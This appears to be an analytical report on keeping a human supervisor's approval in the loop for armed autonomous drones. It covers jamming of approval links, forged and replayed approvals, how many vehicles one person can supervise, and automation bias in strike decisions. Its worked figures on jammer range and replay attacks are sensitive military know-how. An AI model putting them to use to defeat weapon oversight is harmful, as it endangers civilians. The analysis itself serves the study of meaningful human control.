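Encryption keeps the enemy from reading a message but does not protect it against jamming, because the receiver still has to pick the signal out of the noise.

A jammer with ten times the power at a quarter of the distance would use up the whole 22 dB margin. The sender could gain another 10 dB by slowing down further, to 20 bits per second, but the approval would then take ten seconds. At any data rate, a given jammer can block the approval if it is close enough, and a launcher's crew has good reason to keep one nearby.

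### The approval faces the harder direction

Jamming disrupts receivers, not transmitters. The approval has to reach a receiver on a vehicle that may be flying over the enemy's jammers. Those jammers interfere with the vehicle's request and its picture only if enough of their power reaches the supervisor's antenna, which is farther from the enemy.

Suppose a vehicle is 100 kilometers from its supervisor, and a jammer is 10 kilometers beyond the vehicle on the same line. All three transmit with equal power and similar antennas, and nothing blocks the signals. The jammer is ten times closer to the vehicle than the supervisor is, so its signal arrives there a hundred times stronger, which is the 20 dB in the example above. The supervisor is 110 kilometers from the jammer and 100 kilometers from the vehicle, so it receives a slightly stronger signal from the vehicle than from the jammer.

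At 50 kilobits per second, the picture has a margin of about 31 dB above what the receiver needs, but an approval sent at the same rate has only 10 dB. Slowing the approval to 200 bits per second raises its margin to 34 dB and makes the two directions about equally safe. Using the same data rate in both directions would waste the approval's main advantage, which is that it is short enough to send slowly.

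A jammed link can work in one direction and fail in the other. Warrington ranks this as the jammer's second-best result, after silence both ways. It can confuse the supervisor, who receives a clear picture of the launcher and sends an answer that never reaches the vehicle. The vehicle can confirm each approval over the working direction, so the supervisor knows to repeat any approval that isn't confirmed. Cancelling an approval is just as hard as giving one, because the cancellation must also reach the vehicle.

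The supervisor's ground station or large aircraft can carry a stronger transmitter and a bigger antenna than a small drone can. Ten times the transmitter power adds 10 dB at the vehicle's receiver. Cutting the data rate tenfold helps as much, but the message then takes ten times as long to send.

### Relays, antennas and the risk of being found

Shortening the last hop helps more. If a relay flies 10 kilometers from the vehicle in the example, its signal arrives as strong as the jammer's instead of a hundred times weaker, a gain of 20 dB. Even an approval sent at 50 kilobits per second would then have a margin of 30 dB before subtracting what the receiver needs. Tousley, the DARPA office director, relied on the same effect when he argued that a link between two nearby missiles is hard to jam.

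A relay is also a receiver that can be jammed, and an approval must get through every hop. If three hops each work 90 percent of the time, independently, a message gets through 73 percent of the time. A request and its answer both get through only 53 percent of the time. In a simulated mission, *Communications-Aware NMPC for Multi-Rotor Aerial Relay Networks Under Jamming Interference* (2026) therefore has a relay drone move to strengthen whichever link is weakest as it passes messages between a base station and a moving vehicle.

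Losing a relay can cut communication between two parts of a swarm. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of mixed swarms, finds that dedicated high-flying relays with long endurance are more robust than networks in which all vehicles are equals. If several routes exist, the network can send messages around a jammed area, which *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls bypass.

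CERBERUS shows how hard relays are to place even without an enemy. Its walking robots dropped small radio nodes behind them. The nodes had a reliable range of about 100 meters in a straight tunnel and often much less around corners. Tranzatto and colleagues cite research in which moving a robot by a few centimeters changed the received power significantly. The team had its supervisor choose the drop points because it did not trust software to do so. Radio is more predictable in open air than in a mine, but a relay over a battlefield also has to avoid being shot down.

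Directional antennas can also reduce jamming. An array of many small antenna elements can combine their signals so that those from the jammer's direction cancel out. According to Ghashghai, airborne systems typically remove another 20 to 60 dB of jamming this way, depending on the number of elements, the number of jammers and the movement of the aircraft. Even 20 dB would cancel the jammer in the example. But Ghashghai estimates that an array of 250 elements weighs 45 pounds (20 kilograms), and Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, judge such arrays unsuitable for small drones.

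This cancelling does not hide the vehicle when it transmits. The enemy can locate the vehicle by listening for its signals, and an approval system makes it transmit just when it has found something the enemy has reason to defend, whereas a vehicle that attacks without asking can stay silent. This is a real military disadvantage of requiring approval, and a commander could reasonably cite it as a reason to drop the approval step.

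Short messages are harder to detect. Ghashghai calculates that if a transmission is cut from ten seconds to ten milliseconds, its signal must be roughly 15 dB stronger for a simple listening receiver to detect it. A 4-millisecond alert is therefore much harder to detect than a 3.2-second picture, and either is harder to detect than continuous video. Spreading the signal and aiming a narrow beam up at a relay also make detection harder. Receiving an approval does not expose the vehicle, because it does not have to transmit, but sending the approval may expose the relay.

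### Jammers that follow, sweep or learn

The processing gain formula applies when the jammer does not know the pattern and has to spread its power over the whole band. Some jammers are more selective, and their success depends partly on how the friendly radio spreads its signal. A common spreading method is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch together among many channels in an order known only to them.

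*Ultra-CAN* (2026), a study of an eight-channel drone radio, compares four kinds of jammer by the share of transmissions they hit. A jammer that covers the whole band hits every transmission, but it has to divide its power among all the channels. A jammer that covers a quarter of the channels hits a quarter of the transmissions, and one that sweeps blindly from channel to channel hits about an eighth. The sender can repeat a short approval to make it more likely that at least one copy gets through. If each copy has an independent one-in-four chance of being hit, four copies will all be hit only 0.4 percent of the time.

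The fourth kind, the follower, detects which channel is in use and jams it. Its success depends on how quickly it reacts, how long the radio stays on a channel, and how far the signal and noise must travel. In the example with the supervisor 100 kilometers from the vehicle and the jammer 10 kilometers beyond, the signal has to travel past the vehicle to the jammer and the noise has to travel back. Even if the jammer reacted instantly, the noise would reach the vehicle 67 microseconds after the signal. *Ultra-CAN* considers radios that stay on a channel for 10 to 160 microseconds. The fastest would always have left the channel before the noise arrived, but the slowest might still be on it.

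A jammer that can predict the next channel does not have this delay. Radios that learn which channels work best tend to return to them, and a jammer can learn this pattern. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) simulates a radio that limits its risk of being jammed, at a somewhat lower data rate. An approval needs so little data that the limit could be set very low. But the simulated radio knows in advance how likely the jammer is to attack each channel. A vehicle over hostile territory would have to estimate this from the messages it failed to receive.

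Field trials give another reason for caution about radios that adapt by learning. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (McManus, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes flights of up to nine drones with spread-spectrum radios and no jamming. The data rate fluctuated strongly even between two radios 30 meters apart on hovering drones. Software that tried to learn the best receiver setting during flight settled on one in one trial but not in another less than fifteen minutes apart. The margins in the worked example should therefore be treated as averages, and a vehicle may have to ask for approval when the link is worse than average.

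New hardware could let radios hop across a wider band. *Ultra-broadband Anti-Jamming Communication via a Rydberg Atomic Receiver* (2026) reports a laboratory receiver that uses atoms instead of a conventional antenna and can hop between frequencies anywhere from 100 kilohertz to 20 gigahertz. It tolerated at least 16 dB more interference with hopping than without. The jammer in that test transmitted on a single frequency, which is the easiest kind for a hopping radio to avoid.

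Yang and colleagues still list fast-moving swarms and intelligent jammers among the main unsolved problems. Sharifi and colleagues add that results are hard to compare because researchers test their defenses against very different jammers and measure success in very different ways.

### Forged and replayed approvals

An enemy who cannot block an approval might try to fake one. Deferral makes this more dangerous than it is for most radio traffic, because a 200-bit message is enough to make the vehicle attack. Every approval therefore needs authentication, which proves that it came from the supervisor and that nobody has altered it.

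In a typical scheme, the supervisor's equipment calculates a code from the message and a secret key, and the vehicle repeats the calculation. If tampering or noise has changed even one bit of the message, the codes don't match and the vehicle discards the message. The 200-bit approval reserves 120 bits for this code, which proves who sent the answer and takes up more of the message than the answer itself. At 200 bits per second, the approval takes one second to send, and the code accounts for 0.6 seconds of that.

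Ordinary drones are a poor model for securing this link. Sharifi and colleagues report that MAVLink, a protocol widely used between small drones and their ground stations, sends messages in plain text. Its second version has optional message signing, but few operators use it. An attacker can intercept, change or resend commands. They recommend that the drone and ground station each verify the other. If the supervisor of an armed vehicle cannot verify a request, they might approve an attack based on an image the enemy has faked.

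An enemy who recovers a shot-down vehicle may be able to extract its cryptographic keys. If all vehicles share one key, the enemy can then forge approvals for the rest of the group, so each vehicle should have its own. Sharifi and colleagues describe a scheme that derives a drone's identity from tiny manufacturing differences in its chips, so that whoever captures the drone cannot copy that identity.

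Replay, in which the enemy resends a genuine approval, is harder to stop because the approval's code is correct. Tying each approval to a numbered request solves the simple case, since the vehicle can refuse a number it has already used. But an enemy could block an approval, record it, and deliver it ten minutes later. The vehicle would accept it, because the number is unused, the request is still open, and the code matches. By then the launcher may have left and a bus may be standing in its place. To prevent this, the approval must state when the supervisor gave it, and the vehicle must reject it once the approval window (the time for which it stays valid) has closed. The vehicle therefore needs its own accurate clock, because the enemy may also be jamming GPS, the usual source of exact time.

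## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

CODE's planned link could deliver about nine 20-kilobyte pictures in 30 seconds, but a supervisor might need that long to judge just one. If enough vehicles send requests, the supervisor will run out of time long before the link reaches capacity.

Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively at once the fan-out (FO). The basic formula uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back up:

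FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a vehicle can search alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of the supervisor's time. During those five minutes the supervisor can give 30 seconds each to ten other vehicles, so the fan-out is 11. This works only if each vehicle needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the one before. In practice, vehicles sometimes need help at the same time, and some have to wait.

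### How waiting lowers fan-out

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, ran several of the main studies on this problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits 30 seconds before the supervisor gets to it, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6. A vehicle may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could handle.

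They measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them reserve officer trainees or active-duty officers. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, but the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in the easier 30-minute session and 13 times in the harder one. In three of the four versions of the software, participants also had to arm and fire the weapons. These versions showed the schedule as a table, as a graphical timeline, or as a timeline with suggestions for avoiding busy periods. In the fourth version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

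The longest delays came from problems that nobody had noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, and others let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software.

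Under deferral, the interface can announce a request with a tone, as CODE's did, so supervisors should miss requests less often than in this experiment, where people had to keep track of when to fire. But a tone doesn't help much if the supervisor is concentrating on something else. The participants who received scheduling suggestions became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues formed.

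The smallest drop, 36 percent, came with the version that gave people only a veto. A commander could cite this as a reason to put the supervisor on the loop instead of in it. However, only three people used each version, and other experiments suggest the opposite. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews these experiments. In one series with up to four aircraft, people performed best and understood the situation best when the software had to wait for their consent.

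### Five aircraft or twelve missiles

The same review compares how many vehicles people could supervise effectively in different simulations. When people had some help with navigation and approved the software's proposals, the studies converged on four or five vehicles. One study found that a single operator attacking air defenses could supervise at most about five combat drones. When its model included penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four.

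The highest figure was 12, for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues class this system as one in which software suggests an action and a person must approve it, so requiring approval does not by itself limit a supervisor to five vehicles. The missiles did all their own flying and navigation, and the operator dealt only with the mission. They also flew fast and did not return, which left little time or fuel for more than high-level direction from a person. An armed drone that spends hours looking for pop-up targets could require many more decisions than a missile flying to a known target.

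These figures are hard to compare. The reviewers had to estimate each system's level of automation afterwards, and most of the studies relied on experts' observations to judge whether an operator's performance was acceptable. All the studies took place in simulators.

Newer interfaces have not removed the problem. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore a headset showing a miniature 3D city, with 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting its buildings. The researchers froze the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked about the drones and the mission. The pilots' average score for knowing the state of the drones fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their self-rated workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

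Even so, the larger fleets got more done. Multiplying the average output per drone by the number of drones gives about 198 inspection points for five drones, 382 for ten and 482 for fifteen, out of 532 on the site. With fifteen drones, though, the pilots mostly stopped improving routes and dealt with alerts instead. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. A supervisor who approves attacks can't safely rely on alerts like this, even to get more done, because an alert about one target may be hard to judge without knowing what the other vehicles have seen nearby.

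### One commander and a hundred robots

A much larger number comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA program on using swarms of robots in cities. At its final field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team led by Raytheon BBN sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its title's question with an emphatic yes. On one day a single "swarm commander" deployed 103 different vehicles, though some were simulated.

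The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team prepared a mission plan, and the commander signaled the start of each part. The commander could also order a preset tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose nearby robots with the right equipment. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

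To measure workload, the researchers used a noise meter and had the commander wear a microphone that recorded speech and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Two commanders took turns over the twelve shifts with usable data. Of 12,181 scores, 377 (about 3 percent) were in overload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

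The scores are rough. The commanders could not wear eye trackers under their headsets, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from an earlier model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise. Stress probably pushed some scores up, because it raises the heart rate even in someone who is standing still. The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did.

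The peaks depended less on the number of robots than on what the commander had to do with them. On November 16 the team launched as many robots as it could in front of visitors. Robots blocked one another over the launch area, and the commander stepped in to clear them sooner than usual. In the first 35 minutes of the shift, 16 percent of the scores were in overload, compared with about 5 percent for the rest of the shift. The highest score of the exercise came while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been lost to the simulated enemy.

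The next day, the robots' radio network kept failing, and the same commander spent the record 4 minutes and 15 seconds in overload while trying to give orders to only 30 simulated vehicles. Within half an hour the system was working better, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and the scores stayed mostly in the normal range.

Both commanders named choosing individual robots as a cause of high workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose. In one case, this commander had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about giving orders while position reports were running at least half a minute late.

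These moments are most like approving attacks. The commander had to consider each choice separately, sometimes with out-of-date information, and a mistake could hurt someone. A preset play saves effort because one order covers many robots, but attacks can't get that saving when each target needs its own approval.

In other ways the exercise was much easier than approving lethal strikes. The targets were printed codes called AprilTags, which stood for hostile fighters, bombs, noncombatants and other things. A robot read the code and looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a timber truck. Robots could disable a hostile tag over Bluetooth when they got close enough, and Adams and colleagues describe no step in which a person first had to approve this. They acknowledge that real image recognition could produce more false identifications,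 and that these, or the need to display the software's confidence level, might increase the workload. They measured the commanders' workload, but not how often their decisions were right.

The commanders were not typical users, since both had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Although one person can give orders to a hundred robots, these commanders did not run the whole operation alone. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and revived disabled drones, and a team member told the commander which tactics to order. An OFFSET team described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) divided the work into five roles, including a commander who planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm, a separate swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health.

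### A queue of requests

Supervising attacks is easier to analyze as a queue, like the line at a bank with one teller. Researchers have already used this approach for uncrewed vehicles. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes research using a simulation in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

Suppose each vehicle sends a request every five minutes on average, at random times, and the supervisor handles requests one at a time. A review takes 30 seconds on average, but the length varies, with many short reviews and a few long ones. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to answer is

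W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The average wait, including the review itself, is 1 / (μ − λ) minutes, where μ is the number of reviews the supervisor can complete per minute and λ is the number of requests that arrive per minute. The supervisor can complete 2 reviews per minute, and six vehicles together send 1.2 requests per minute, so the average wait is 1 / (2 − 1.2), or 1.25 minutes.

| Vehicles | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait, including review | Chance of waiting more than 3 minutes |
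|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.7 minutes | 1% |
| 6 | 60% | 1.25 minutes | 9% |
| 7 | 70% | 1.7 minutes | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 5 minutes | 55% |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Going from six vehicles to nine increases requests by half but makes the average wait four times as long. With ten vehicles, requests arrive on average as fast as the supervisor can review them, and the queue grows without limit because idle time in a quiet spell can't be used later when several requests arrive together. If the requests were evenly spaced, the supervisor could just keep up.

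Nine vehicles are probably too many in practice. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. In this example the supervisor reaches that point with seven vehicles, even without spending any time setting tasks, changing routes or talking to a commander.

The result depends on how much review times vary and how requests arrive. Review times probably vary, since a launcher in an empty field takes less thought than one beside a hospital. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait with nine vehicles would drop from 5 minutes to 2.75. Requests may also arrive in clusters, because several aircraft can find the same group of enemy vehicles at about the same time, which would lengthen the waits.

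In the model, a vehicle can also send new requests while it waits for an answer. If each vehicle stopped searching until it got its answer, ten vehicles could never have more than ten requests outstanding, and the average wait would be only about 1.4 minutes. But the queue would stay short because each vehicle would spend more than a fifth of its time waiting instead of searching.

Errors by the recognition software also limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. Suppose six vehicles start reporting twice as many objects because the software often mistakes trucks for launchers. They now send 2.4 requests per minute, more than the supervisor can review. The supervisor could spend less time on each picture, but then each approval would be a weaker check. Raising the software's threshold for sending a request would also shorten the queue, but the software would miss some real targets.

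### When the link comes back

Jamming can turn a manageable queue into a long one. Suppose the supervisor has no requests waiting when the link fails for ten minutes. Six vehicles continue searching and store an average of 12 requests in total, which they send when the link returns. If each includes a 20-kilobyte picture, CODE's link could deliver them in about 38 seconds, but the supervisor would need six minutes to review them.

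New requests keep arriving during those six minutes. The supervisor completes two reviews per minute while 1.2 new requests come in, so the backlog shrinks by 0.8 per minute and takes an average of 15 minutes to clear. With nine vehicles, 18 requests are waiting when the link returns after a ten-minute outage. The backlog then shrinks by 0.2 per minute and takes an average of 90 minutes to clear. If the link fails again before then, the supervisor may never catch up.

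Vehicles can withdraw stored requests for targets they have lost, and software can sort the rest by urgency. But the supervisor still has to take in sudden changes in many parts of the map at once.

The closest experimental evidence on such jumps comes from Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones in four colors. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to report its color and rate their workload. Changing the number of drones by two or four from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight, people were less accurate than when the previous clip had already shown the larger number. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or panic-inducing.

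After large jumps, people rated their workload about the same as when the number stayed constant, even though their accuracy had dropped. A supervisor might therefore make more mistakes after an outage without reporting a higher workload. However, participants only had to spot a missing dot, not work through a backlog or judge a target. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring like the dot task, which leaves people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

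If a second person shared the queue of requests from nine vehicles, the average wait would fall from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds, and the two could clear the 18 stored requests in about nine minutes instead of 90. OFFSET tried two commanders in its last shift, each responsible for half of the team's area. One said this lowered the workload, partly because of trust in the other. The other felt a higher workload from the extra talking and from having to work out which commander had caused something near the boundary. People who only answer requests from a shared queue would have less to coordinate, but adding a second reviewer reduces the staff savings from deferral.

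### Steering and judging

Better autonomy can let one person steer an almost unlimited number of vehicles, because one order can cover any number of them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes software from the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. In this design, a person sets the goals and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

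The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often each vehicle requests approval for an attack and how long each decision takes. If each vehicle sent one request an hour, a supervisor who needed 30 seconds per request could handle 84 vehicles while staying busy 70 percent of the time. If each sent one a minute, two vehicles would be too many, because their requests would take up all of the supervisor's time. Better autonomy could reduce the number, since vehicles that search faster find more possible targets and send more requests.

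If 200 armed aircraft each sent a request every five minutes, one supervisor would have 1.5 seconds for each decision. Giving each request 30 seconds and keeping supervisors busy no more than 70 percent of the time would require 29 supervisors.

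## Is an approval given on a small picture a real decision?

A supervisor with 30 seconds to decide on a request can review only what the vehicle has sent. In CODE's 2016 video, the operator approved a strike with one click after seeing a photograph, a 90 percent confidence figure, a damage diagram and a map.

### Four judgments behind one click

Before approving an attack, the supervisor has to judge what the object is, whether it is a lawful target, who is nearby, and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The parts of a request help much more with some of these judgments than with others.

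| Question | Still picture | Map position | Confidence score | Damage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Shape and size, if enough pixels cover it | Whether such an object is plausible there | How well it matches what the software has learned | Nothing |
| Is it a lawful target? | Markings and visible weapons, but not earlier behavior | Whether it stands on a known protected site | Nothing about how people are using it | Nothing |
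| Who is nearby? | People in the open at that moment, if the picture is wide and sharp enough | Known homes, schools and hospitals | Nothing, unless the software also looks for people | Only people already in its data |
| Is the harm proportionate? | Part of the surroundings | Part of the surroundings | How likely the strike is to hit the wrong thing | Likely physical damage, but not the military value of the strike |

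Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they have been doing, which a still picture doesn't show. Scharre, who served in a sniper team in Afghanistan, describes a girl of five or six, with two goats, who walked a long, slow loop around the team. The team later realized she was reporting its position by radio to Taliban fighters. A photograph from above would have shown a child with goats. Scharre writes that the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting, but that everyone knew it would have been wrong.

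People can also misread who is in a picture. *Above the Law* (2023), an article on drone imagery and the law of war, describes an attack on several figures who turned out to be young children. The attack killed four children and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation blamed a misinterpretation of the drone imagery that had triggered the attack. The article cites the case as an example of growing reliance on real-time aerial imagery, which carries far more information than one small still.

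A damage diagram may look more precise than it is. In the CODE video, the hospital was just outside the expected damage area. If an aircraft navigating without GPS misjudged the target's position by 50 meters, such a hospital could be inside the actual damage area. The diagram also won't account for a bus that has just pulled up unless the aircraft has detected it.

### What a score of 90 percent means

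The share of objects scored at 90 percent that are really launchers depends partly on how common launchers are in the area, so it may not be the nine in ten a supervisor might assume. Suppose the software flags 90 percent of launchers and mistakenly flags 5 percent of other trucks. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95 percent of its alerts are correct. In a valley with 100 other trucks for every launcher, only 15 percent are correct, because it produces five false alerts for every 0.9 correct ones. Engineers can adjust the score for this, but only if they know roughly how many trucks are in the valley.

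*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a scenario in which a woman authorizes a strike on a ship. She has time to read the software's 94 percent confidence score, but not to ask what the remaining six percent contains or whether the training data included that type of hull from that angle.

The second question matters because software can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar surroundings. A 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system. Its first training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine until developers added images from there.

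### How much a 20-kilobyte picture shows

Scharre argues that approving targets takes little bandwidth because people are extremely good at recognizing objects. A picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes may look fuzzy, he writes, but an untrained person can still make out trucks or military vehicles in it. He gives no test results for this. File size alone doesn't show whether a person could recognize an object, because that depends on how many pixels cover it.

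Designers of military cameras often use the Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb from US Army research in the 1950s. By these criteria, converted to pixels, an observer has an even chance of noticing an object when about two pixels span its narrower side. Telling a truck from a tank takes about eight, and identifying the exact type takes about 13.

An uncompressed 20-kilobyte picture with a resolution of one foot covers a square about 43 meters across. A truck 2.5 meters wide is only eight pixels wide, so an observer has only an even chance of telling it from a tank. Compression improves this a lot. At one bit per pixel, a file of the same size holds 400 by 400 pixels. If each pixel covers 10 centimeters, the truck is 25 pixels wide.

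Scharre's claim is therefore plausible for a compressed close-up from a good camera, if netting or smoke doesn't hide the vehicle. But the supervisor in the launcher hunt has to tell a launcher from a timber truck, which is harder than recognizing a truck. The two may be the same size, and the launcher's crew may have tried to make them look alike.

Judging who is nearby takes much more detail. An adult seen from above is roughly half a meter across, which is less than two pixels at one foot per pixel and five pixels at 10 centimeters per pixel. Neither is enough to recognize a person reliably, let alone to tell an adult from a child.

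The close-up also covers only 40 meters. At 30 centimeters per pixel, a file of the same size would cover 120 meters, but the truck would again be eight pixels wide. The vehicle could send one of each in 6.4 seconds over CODE's planned link. A second wide picture three seconds later would also help, because someone walking would have moved about four meters. The supervisor could then see that a faint dot was probably a person or an animal, though not whether it was a soldier.

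### When people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, for example by approving an attack on a timber truck that the software has mislabeled as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by overlooking a family next to a launcher because the software didn't mark them.

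Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily bad advice changes people's minds. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight gray pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each with a symbol showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, although participants didn't know that. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

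When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. This happened even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedures. The picture that reappeared also contained nothing that showed the right answer, so participants had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's assessment.

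Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings, wingtips and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which they could check against what they had seen, and could change their answer.

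In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between participants, were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

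The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest people rely on the machine most when they can't see the answer for themselves. A small picture may be enough for a supervisor to confirm that the object is a launcher, but not to check the software's finding that nobody is near it.

More accurate software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After 50 correct reports in a row, a supervisor has little reason to expect that the software will mistake a timber truck for a launcher in the next one.

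Rejecting good advice can be just as serious a mistake as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

They also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and the participant had no reason to switch. The number of trials used to calculate it is about what the design would produce if those trials were included.

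### Requiring consent or allowing a veto

In the earlier experiment with four simulated aircraft, three versions of the software required the operator's consent to fire, and the fourth allowed only a veto. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the veto version did best on several measures, but that its aircraft mistakenly destroyed more friendly targets.

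The difference probably comes from what happens when the operator does nothing. Orders could change during the mission so that a target was no longer allowed. If an operator forgot the change and didn't act, the target survived under consent but not under the veto.

The veto version's advantage was also limited. In the busier session, its overall performance score was significantly better than that of the version with scheduling suggestions, which had overwhelmed its users, but not significantly better than those of the two simpler versions that required consent. Each version had only three users, so none of these differences is firm. The mistaken attacks are still a good reason not to judge such systems by speed alone.

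*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from JAPCC, a military research center on air power, recommends requiring the operator's consent rather than relying on a veto, because consent keeps the operator actively engaged. It makes an exception for situations with almost no time to respond.

A required action is a weak safeguard if the operator misunderstands what it does. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the second of two friendly-fire accidents with the Patriot air defense system during the Iraq war. After the first, the Army put launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the order automatically triggered an engagement. CODE's operator had two kinds of click, one to confirm a classification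 and one to approve a strike, and confusing them could also cause an unintended strike.

### The vehicle chooses the evidence

The supervisor checks the software's label against a picture that the software may also have chosen. If the software mistakes a timber truck for a launcher and the vehicle sends the frame with the highest confidence score, the supervisor sees the frame in which the truck looked most like a launcher.

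Suppose shadows make the truck look like a launcher in one frame out of 50. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one such frame in 100 would be 87 percent. The supervisor would see that frame and none of the ordinary ones. Neighboring frames often share shadows, so the real chance would be lower, but the software would still tend to pick the frames it had misread.

The label can also influence how the supervisor sees the picture. Participants in both advice experiments gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, but CODE's operator received a suggested classification to confirm and so never had to form an opinion without it. An interface could hide the label until the supervisor has named the object. The supervisor would then form an opinion independently of the machine, although Holbrook and colleagues' participants often abandoned their own answers when the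 robot disagreed.

### A human signature on a machine's judgment

Michael Carey, who leads an AI governance group, argues that hurried approvals are worse than useless. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war website at West Point, he writes that approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks modern warfare takes these away. He says an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is not exercising judgment, and that such approval often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

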